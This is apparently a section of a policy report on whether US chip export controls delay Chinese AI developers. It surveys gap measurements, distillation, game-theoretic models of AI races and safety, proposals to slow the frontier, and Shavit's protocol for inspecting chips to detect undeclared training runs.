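Several groups have measured how far Chinese developers trail. For each day from 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculated how long it had been since the best American model was no better than the best Chinese one. In 2026 it used a similar method to compare open-weight and closed models. The two comparisons overlap heavily, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* give figures for cyber skills. yaroslavvb (2026) made a smaller calculation from public scores in *How far behind is open-source AI?*.

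| Comparison | Source | Date of data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, general ability | Epoch AI | January 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open and closed models, general ability | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models, general ability | yaroslavvb | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
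| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | UK AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the spread comes from method. The shortest figure measures the gap on the day GLM-5.2 came out, when the gap is smallest. Epoch AI averages over every day, including the weeks between the follower's releases, when the gap grows by a day each day. Epoch AI's four-month figure also depends on a lenient test. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counts the open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher, the gap becomes six months. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, or about seven months of progress, since Epoch AI finds that the frontier gains 14 points a year.

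The choice of benchmarks matters even more. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier, whereas CAISI found it comparable to GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI chose its tests, some of which were private, before it saw the results. On a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

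CAISI combines its benchmarks into one estimate of each model's ability, based on which tasks the model solves and how difficult they are. V4 Pro scored about 800 points, and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the test, scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as high as V4 Pro's.

Private tests tend to show larger gaps. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post by people who run their own private benchmark, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's four-month gap would give CAISI's eight. The post also says private tests may overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve the models badly and make them look weaker.

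The cyber figures suggest that the gap narrowed and may then have widened. UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Import AI 465* (Clark 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that the institute's later figure is based on 70 tests of narrow skills and that the gap is somewhat longer in multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's October figure uses a different index, so the rise since July may not be real.

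A single release can also change how large the American lead appears for a few weeks. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, voters on the comparison site Arena preferred its front-end code to that of the best American models, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the six- to twelve-month lead as gone. A week later, NIST published results from a test of attacks on a browser component, in which Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of attack in none of the 41 tasks and the strongest American models achieved it in 20 on average. By mid-September, Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth in one ranking of general ability, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that the gap could reach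 nine months.

### Why a small gap does not show that controls failed

The delay caused by export controls is the difference between the actual gap and the gap there would have been without them, and nobody can observe that second gap. Critics can point out that Chinese developers were only four to eight months behind in 2026, after more than three years of controls. But the chip shortage could account for all of a seven-month gap, if Chinese developers would otherwise have drawn level, or none of it, if they would have trailed by seven months anyway. The controls may even have narrowed the gap by pushing developers to use their chips more efficiently.

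Epoch AI's index starts in January 2023, three months after the first controls, so it can't be used to compare the gap before and after they began. Even with earlier data, the controls' effect would be hard to isolate, because Chinese companies could reduce it with stockpiled chips, legal H800s and, later, rented chips, and Beijing also restricted some Nvidia chips.

Meta offers a partial comparison because it could buy as many chips as it could afford. Its Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 133 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139 of Alibaba's Qwen3, released the same month. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155 in Epoch AI's newer table, ahead of the best Chinese model at 152. Having plenty of chips did not put Meta at the frontier, but it may have helped Meta recover. No Chinese developer had the same access to chips, so the example is consistent with export controls causing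 either a long delay or a short one.

A benchmark also tests one copy of a finished model, so it doesn't measure how many customers the developer can serve or how many ideas its researchers dropped for lack of chips. Two laboratories with equal scores can differ tenfold in both, and the one with more chips is better placed to produce the next model.

### What Chinese developers say

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem, and that money never had been. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed about twice as much compute as the best foreign developers to get the same results because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they learned less from their data. By the formula, that fourfold handicap would turn a fivefold shortage of hardware into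 a 20-fold shortage of effective compute, and lengthen the delay from 7 months to 13.

DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on V3.2 said that the model had less knowledge of the world than leading closed models because DeepSeek had trained it with less computation. A month later Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, leaving too little for research, while American rivals spent heavily on the next generation. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American companies within three to five years at 20% or less.

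These statements are useful evidence because the speakers knew their own chip budgets. But they also had reasons to stress the shortage, since it makes a laboratory's results look more impressive and excuses its model's weaknesses. DeepSeek's remark about world knowledge is the most convincing of the three because it admits a specific weakness and attributes it to a specific cause.

Moonshot's forecasts are the most precise, though they reached the public through unnamed sources. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, Moonshot has released a major model every six months. It expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, which capacity inside China could not replace. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027 instead of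 early in the year. By the formula, a six-month delay corresponds to losing about three-quarters of a developer's compute, which is plausible for a company that prefers to rent abroad. If every later interval also doubled, the model after K4 would be a year late.

### Separating the controls from other causes

The November 2026 rule on rented chips is a better test than the national averages because it affected some Chinese developers much more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while others train in China on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind schedule during 2027 and the others don't, the rule is the likely cause, but if they all fall behind, something else probably contributed.

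Another possible cause of delay is the effort by American companies to stop Chinese developers from learning from their models. That effort intensified in the same autumn, and Z.ai's case shows how hard it is to separate its effects from those of the new chip rule. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against copying, and said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If the source is right, the rule cannot explain the whole delay.

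Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that a shortage of chips slows pretraining, the long and expensive run that gives a flagship model its basic abilities. He said safeguards against copying slow the updates between flagships, which depend on post-training, the stage that refines how a model handles particular tasks. If he is right, chip controls will mainly delay flagship models, and a count of all releases could miss their effect.

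### What shortens the delay

The formula already assumes that good methods spread freely, and they often do. Chinese and American laboratories both publish papers on how they train their models. Sometimes a laboratory can follow another's result without a paper explaining it. OpenAI did not explain how it trained its first reasoning models, released in September 2024, but their performance showed that teaching a model to work through problems at length was worth the expense. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and described how it was trained.

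Distillation also lets a follower skip part of the leader's computation, so it can bring the delay below what the formula gives. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Those answers contain the results of trial and error that another developer has already done. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that looked like distillation and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times. That month, three US security agencies, including the FBI and the NSA, also accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, The Korea Times reports. Moonshot has denied that the performance of its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture.

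If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), 200 million exchanges would total 400 billion tokens, less than 3% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. A developer that distils still needs the chips for pretraining. This supports Chan's division between the two stages, and distillation therefore eases a chip shortage without removing it.

Distillation also cannot teach a follower skills that the leader's public models do not reveal, and American companies train their public models to refuse help with hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at attacking software than its general scores would imply. These skills are among the most dangerous, so the delay could be longest for the skills where delay matters most. The distillation explanation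 is still a guess, because no one has tested how much distilled data went into Kimi K3.

The leading AI companies must act together to stop distillation, much as supplier countries must act together to withhold chipmaking tools. One of Reuters' sources says Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's models when Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy.

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to train the model. At one byte per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters, the reported size of GLM-5.5, takes up about 3 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. A few dozen chips can run one copy, so controls that block large training clusters would barely hinder the thief. But the stolen model goes out of date, and to keep up, the thief has to either steal the next one or train it, which requires a large cluster.

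A developer that gets twice as much from each chip as its rivals halves its compute shortfall, which cuts about three months from the delay in the first column of the table of delays. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models three or four times its size. If others confirm this, the company has made up for part of its chip shortage through engineering. Its rivals will also learn the technique if it publishes the design.

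### Who gains from efficiency

A chip shortage may still delay a developer's progress to new capabilities, even as cheaper training reduces the number of chips it needs for a given level of performance. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that greater efficiency has two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, because the cost of reaching it falls. The performance effect lets every developer reach a higher level with the computing power it already has. Developers with the most computing power therefore still tend to reach new capabilities first.

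Suppose a leader has 100 units of computing power and a follower has 10, neither buys more, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The follower's chips do the work of 30 of today's units after one year, 90 after two, and 100 after about 25 months. The follower can then train anything the leader could train at the start. But the leader has used the same algorithms, so its chips now do the work of 1,000 units, and the follower still has only a tenth as much effective computing power for developing new capabilities.

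The argument holds only if the leader can use the improvement at its own scale. A method that works only in small training runs would help the follower catch up, and so would a shortage of good data that left the leader with idle chips. A method that works only on very large clusters would widen the gap. The lead also loses its value on tasks with a natural limit. Once two models can both find every flaw in a piece of software, more computing power makes neither better at it.

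The risk of an accident can depend more on whether a developer reaches a dangerous level of capability than on how far it trails the leader. If a capability becomes dangerous at 100 units of today's computing power, a developer held to 10 units reaches it in 25 months as algorithms become more efficient, however far ahead the leader is by then. If the developer's stock of chips also grows fivefold a year, it reaches that level in ten months. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that governments should expect dangerous capabilities to spread, and should use the leaders' early experience of them to prepare defences.

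## Whether a longer lead makes the race safer

Chip controls may leave some developers several months further behind the leader. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on how both sides respond. The leader could spend the extra time on precautions or carry on as before, and the follower could accept its position or take risks to catch up. Economists and political scientists have built simple mathematical models of such races, with conflicting results about the effect of a longer lead. The results differ mostly because of different assumptions about who can cause a disaster and what a follower can still win.

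### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that much later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution lowers a team's chance of winning. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

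Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses *s*, overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up holds back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which means *s* can be no higher than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses

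safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

The chance of disaster is whatever remains:

| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |

At full enmity, raising the lead from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the chance of disaster from 90% to 70%. A control that took chips from the leader until the two teams were level would raise that chance to 100%. Nobody knows how to convert months of lead into units of *c*, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model's useful result is that a leader takes more care when its lead is larger.

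The lead in the formula is the gap between the top two teams, both of which were American in 2026. If a Chinese developer in fourth place loses its chips, the gap and the leader's safety stay the same. The model supports chip controls on China only if the American companies act as one team, but they compete hard with each other.

A longer lead over China would still leave laboratories competing with one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much that competition could matter, using a model in which three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. All of them suffer if any one causes a catastrophe, but the first to arrive wins a commercial prize. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the laboratories compete,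 they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on that spending stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario and did not measure them, so the difference between the two cases matters more than the exact figures. When only one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

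Armstrong and his co-authors also gave every team the same enmity and the same payoffs. Their teams differ in capability but not in how much they value safety, and the argument for slowing careless developers is about that second difference. Their reasoning can be extended to cover it. Suppose the runner-up thinks a disaster is impossible. It will then overtake whenever it can, cutting its safety to 0 if necessary, so the leader has to keep its safety no higher than its lead to stay ahead, just as at full enmity. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.3. A longer lead still helps, but each unit of it adds half as much safety. If instead the leader thinks a disaster is impossible, it has no reason to take precautions, and a longer lead does not make it more careful.

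The model also leaves out the most direct reason for delaying a careless developer. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a careless team that comes second does no harm. In reality, that team could still have an accident a year after the leader finishes, and the delay would help if other people used that year to prepare.

### Followers who gamble

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a race between rival states instead of companies and find that a gap can be more dangerous than a tie. Each state can deploy a new technology at once or wait until it understands the risks better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because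 the laggard can compete without gambling.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a disaster does a laggard 1 unit of harm and losing the race does it *e* units, where *e* is its enmity. If the laggard waits, it is sure to lose. If it deploys early, it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A capable laggard also has a 50% chance of winning and a 30% chance of losing, so its expected harm from deploying early is 0.2 + 0.3*e*. That is less than the harm from waiting when *e* is above about 0.29. A weaker laggard with only a 10% chance of winning gambles when *e* is above about 0.67. One with no chance of winning never gambles when *e* is below 1.

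Two assumptions explain the difference from Armstrong's result. First, luck partly decides this race, so a laggard with an inferior system might still win, whereas Armstrong's leader always cuts safety just enough to stay ahead. Second, either state can cause the disaster. Under these assumptions, the effect of a chip control depends on where the laggard starts. A severe shortage could make a capable laggard give up, while a mild one could leave a previously level and fairly cautious rival behind and desperate. Chinese developers, a few months behind with strong models, look more like a capable laggard than a hopeless one.

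Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they are ahead or behind in a simulated AI race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Players chose Unsafe more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead.

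This fits both halves of the theory, since players who were ahead became more cautious and players who were behind took more risks. But the evidence is weak. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and found no significant difference. They looked at race position only afterwards. When both players had just played Safe, the effect of a lead on the leader's caution was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so nobody had to worry about a shared catastrophe.

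*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns about publishing safety methods during a delay. If states are holding back their riskiest technology, making it somewhat safer may lead them to use it. The extra use can cancel part of the safety benefit or outweigh it.

### When the developers differ in care

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) fits chip controls more closely, because its model concerns the price of compute and lets developers differ in how seriously they take safety. A chip shortage acts like a higher price. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster.

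If identical developers all have to pay more, the race becomes safer only if safety gets much harder as systems become more powerful. Suppose every developer cuts its compute for both purposes to a fraction *k* of what it was. The odds of avoiding a disaster then change by a factor of

*k* to the power (α − θβ)

Here α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, halving everyone's compute multiplies the odds of a safe outcome by 1.4. If θ is 0.5 instead, it multiplies them by 0.84, because the lost safety work lowers the odds more than the reduced performance raises them. Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI.

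The results change when one developer gets cheaper compute than the other. A small advantage can make the race more dangerous, but a very large one makes it safe because the other developer can no longer compete and the favoured developer can afford to spend heavily on safety.

If one developer believes safety is hard to achieve and the other believes it is easy, favouring the worried one makes the race safer when their beliefs are far enough apart and only the winner can cause a disaster. When their beliefs are closer together, doing so often reduces safety. The result also fails if either developer can cause a disaster, which is the more realistic assumption for AI agents that can break into other people's systems.

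Jensen and colleagues also tried defining the more careful developer as the one that thinks it would lose more in a disaster. Under this definition, giving the cheap compute to the *less* careful developer was safer in many of their calculations. That developer then feels less pressure and spends more on safety, while the careful one keeps most of its precautions even when it is behind. If the careful developer gets the advantage instead, its rival cuts back on safety to keep up, and the careful one may not be able to make up for the added risk.

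This result weakens the case for denying chips to careless developers, but it has limits. Jensen and colleagues solved their model numerically for many sets of assumptions and did not prove the claims in general. The developers in the model can't leave the race, and they value safety only because a disaster would spoil the prize or harm them. The researchers also studied discounts for one side, whereas a chip control raises the other side's costs and leaves it with less compute for everything. Still, the model supports a severe shortage for a very careless developer more than a mild shortage for a slightly careless one. Existing measures of care are rough, so a government may find it hard to tell which case it faces.

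### Whether leaders slow down when they can

A leader with time to spare may still prefer to use it for further progress. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can race, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate whatever the firms do, and the danger begins when the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge. In one equilibrium, the follower always races, while the leader pauses to let safety or its rival catch up, but only if safety is not too far behind. Otherwise the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it races on despite the danger.

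Whether a leader slows down depends on what it expects its rival to do, as well as on the size of its lead. In one example, the leader has a small lead and its technology is exactly as advanced as safety knowledge allows. It slows down if it expects its rival to slow down once they are level. With the same lead, it races if it expects the rival to race forever, because racing is then worth 0.3448 to the leader and slowing down is worth 0.3396, a difference of only 1.5%.

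*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, in which players fear coming second so much that they race however large the shared catastrophe could be. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. A likely reason for the difference is that Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep earning profits when they fall behind, whereas players in the other model compete for a winner's advantage that makes waiting look pointless.

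Some evidence suggests that real leaders would use a lead for safety. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This makes a lead a condition for pausing, as the argument for chip controls requires. But the condition doesn't oblige the company to pause when it has a lead, and it gives the company a reason to judge its lead too small.

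In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei calls for an extra year or two of alignment work. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Amodei's essay proposes placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to only the first of these without waiting for others, and admitting evaluators does not in itself reduce a company's lead.

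The company heads have mostly said that they would slow down if everyone else did. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would favour a pause if he knew every competitor would join, and he answered "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Such a promise is different from one to slow down when ahead, and it suggests that rivals' agreement matters more to these companies than a few more months of lead.

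US officials have generally treated the lead as something to protect or extend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. It warns that the same reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no limit on speed.

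Commercial pressure also works against restraint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. A leading American developer's closest competitor is usually also American. On balance, the evidence shows that some leading developers want to slow down, but it gives little reason to expect that a longer lead over China would be enough to make them do so.

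### Domestic limits on the leaders

A government could require its companies to spend the lead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by a group that forecasts AI development, suggests four ways for the United States to do this on its own:

- order a temporary halt to improvements in the most capable models;
- make companies use at least, say, 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish;
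- allow them to use only older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier, for AI research;
- set a maximum risk, such as 1% a month, which outside assessors would estimate for each company.

The compute shares would leave only 5% for making models more capable. Publishing the safety research would discourage companies from disguising other work as safety research, because their competitors would get the results for free. The group prefers the risk limit in the long run, but this option depends most on the assessors' judgement, which companies would try to influence and a hostile government could abuse.

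The obvious objection to slowing down is that China would catch up, but a lead gives the leader some time before that happens. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and the follower keeps its usual pace. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in eight months. If the leader works at half speed, catching up takes 16 months, during which the leader makes eight months' worth of progress. In both cases, the leader gains eight months compared with working at full speed.

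An eight-month lead is shorter than the year or two Amodei wants. Chip controls could lengthen it, but not easily. If hardware grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold each year, the delay formula in the previous section implies that extending the lead to two years would require making the follower's chip shortage about 37 times as severe.

AI Futures Project argues that if American companies slowed down, China would take longer to catch up than the size of the American lead implies, because Chinese progress would slow too. Chinese developers would have fewer new models to distil or steal and fewer new methods to borrow. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Those figures imply that Chinese developers would progress at between a third and two-thirds of their usual speed.

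The group's estimate of a year is a judgement, not a measurement, and the effect has limits. After a halt, a follower could still learn from the American models already on sale until it matched them, at which point the effect would end. The effect would also be smaller if American companies blocked distillation, because their rivals would then depend less on American progress. The group expects a slowdown in the United States alone to gain a year or so at most, but thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

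If China came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again. That safeguard works only if officials notice in time, which requires good information about Chinese laboratories' unreleased models.

Weak security could be a reason to slow down. AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state's spies, so racing ahead might give China the most dangerous models almost as soon as they exist. A company that slowed down while it improved its security could end up with a larger lead when the lead matters most.

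The value of a lead also depends on when the leaders use it to slow down. The group expects a month of delay to be worth more late in AI development, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. Its members' median forecasts for AI that fully automates software engineering range from 2027 to 2030. They all favour aggressive limits once it arrives, but disagree about whether to impose them today. A lead built up through chip controls in 2026 would be of little use for a later slowdown if the leaders had already used it up or lost it by then.

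### What the controls may cost

The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* also shows how chip controls could do harm. Safety equals lead divided by enmity, so a control improves safety only if it raises the lead by a larger percentage than it raises enmity. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, which gives a safety level of 0.4. A control that raises the lead to 0.3 and enmity to 0.75 leaves safety unchanged. If enmity rises to 1 instead, safety falls to 0.3 despite the longer lead.

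Chinese state media already describe American proposals to slow AI as a way of holding China back, so enmity could plausibly increase. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race too. Withholding chips differs from racing, but a government that sees its rival do both has little reason to treat the controls as a safety measure. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each doubt whether the other would ever stop. When trust is low enough, neither firm stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.

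Defenders of the controls can answer that the rivalry is older than the controls and has many other causes. The model also defines enmity more narrowly than resentment, as how bad a rival's success would be for the loser. That depends largely on what the winner would do with its AI, so a leader could reduce enmity by sharing the benefits while still withholding the chips. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a similar bargain, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This answer is reasonable, but the United States has not paired its chip controls with such an offer, and nobody has measured how much enmity the controls have added.

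A very long lead carries a different danger, because a rival might attack the leader. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states would be prepared to sabotage a rival close to a decisive advantage in AI, for instance through cyberattacks on its data centres. Large data centres would be easy targets. A government that expects to be permanently dominated has less to lose from an attack than one that expects to be a few months behind, so chip controls could provoke an attack if they work well enough to leave an adversary expecting permanent domination.

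One reply is that a lead of several months falls well short of a decisive advantage. That could change if AI began to speed up its own development, because a few months could then separate very different levels of capability. Another reply is that the threat of sabotage could restrain a leader, which Fudenberg and Koh mention as a possible basis for cooperation between the United States and China. But the threat works only if each side can tell what the other is doing. A state that mistook an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance might attack without cause, and the victim might retaliate.

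Chip controls could also make rivals more secretive. A laboratory that trains on smuggled chips cannot safely publish how much compute it used, and one that rents chips abroad may fear that disclosure will lead to further restrictions. Race models differ on how much harm this secrecy would do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster is less likely when teams know less about capabilities. With two teams at full enmity and capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster is 42% if all capabilities are public, 33% if each team knows only its own, and zero if no team knows any, including its own. This is because a team cuts safety when it finds out that its rival is close behind, and has less reason to if it doesn't know.

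Secrecy does more harm in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because its firms can respond to each other over time. Each firm holds back partly because it expects its rival to start racing if it cheats. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. *Racing to Ruin* finds that openness can do harm here too. If each firm can quickly see whether the other has stopped, each may prefer to wait and stop second. At moderate levels of trust, a small increase in openness can therefore undo an early halt, while a large increase would restore it.

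For AI, the models in which firms keep reacting seem more realistic than one in which each team chooses its safety level once, so lost disclosure probably counts against the controls. It is less clear how much disclosure has been lost. After four years of controls, Chinese laboratories still publish papers and model weights, but they disclose little about their computing power, internal models and accidents. Rivals would need to know about these before trusting them to slow down.

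## Checking what chips are used for

A limit on what companies do with their chips is harder to check than a limit on where the chips are. Suppose a government adopted AI Futures Project's suggestion and required companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers. Location checks could confirm that no chip had left the data centre, but they would not detect a company using the same chips to serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next.

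The exemption for recommender systems in the November 2026 rule on rented chips already has this problem, because a data centre's supplier has few ways to tell whether a shopping site is ranking products or training a language model.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give inspectors two tasks. The first is to check that a developer has described its declared work accurately and that the work follows the rules. The second is to check that no large amount of computing goes undeclared, in either known or hidden data centres.

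### Shavit's protocol

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a six-step protocol for finding forbidden training runs, and much of the later work builds on it. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The protocol relies on how a model's weights change throughout training. The starting weights, the settings and the order of the training data almost entirely determine the weights at any moment, so a copy of the weights works as a fingerprint of the training that produced them.

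1. Chip-producing countries keep a directory of who owns each AI chip.
2. At random moments, a chip's built-in software, or firmware, briefly stops the chip and copies the weights in its memory. A large model is too big for one chip, so each copy, or snapshot, contains only a piece of the model.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the snapshot, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the data, and stores it where the owner can't change it. The owner keeps the snapshot itself.
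4. For every training run, the developer keeps a transcript, which contains the settings, the data in order, and the full weights at regular intervals.
5. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes. The developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for each one.
6. The inspectors pick a few stretches of the transcript, start from the recorded weights, repeat the training and compare the result with the next recorded weights. They allow small differences because hardware never repeats a long calculation exactly.

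If the transcript passes, the inspectors can add up how much compute the run used, look for forbidden data and test the finished model. The snapshots have to come at random moments because an owner who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each one. Repeating only parts of the run saves compute. For example, if the transcript has 100 stretches and inspectors repeat three, they need about 3% of the original compute.

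### How many chips to inspect

Suppose 5% of an owner's chips took part in an undeclared run, and checking any one of them would reveal the run. If 60 of the owner's chips are checked at random, the chance of finding at least one that took part is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, by the formula given earlier for random returns.

| Share of chips in the run | Chance of finding one in 60 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
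|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

A run on 5,000 chips uses 5% of a fleet of 100,000 but only 0.5% of a fleet of a million, where 60 checks would find it about a quarter of the time. A run of a given size is therefore easier to hide in a larger fleet. A government could also spread a run across several companies' chips, so Shavit suggests that international inspectors sample all the owners' chips as a single fleet.

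The calculation fails if the sample isn't random. Suppose the chips are in 20 equal halls and the undeclared run fills one of them. If the inspectors save time by picking three halls at random and checking 20 chips in each, they have a 15% chance of picking the hall with the run. If the owner can steer them to other halls, the chance is zero.

A chip may also have taken part in a training run without recording a snapshot. Shavit assumes that a chip records one every ten days on average. A chip that trained for 30 days then has a 95% chance of holding at least one, so the chance of catching the run with 60 checks hardly changes. If the run lasted only ten days, that chance would fall from 95% to about 85%.

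Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could watch for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. His estimate assumed 10 million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100, and a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. The world's stock of computing power is on course to pass that level around the end of 2026, and more chips would require more inspections. But larger runs are easier to find. On Shavit's assumptions, finding runs the size of Grok 4's, estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take only about five inspectors. These figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from before a run passes the limit cannot prove a violation.

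### Forged transcripts and untrusted chips

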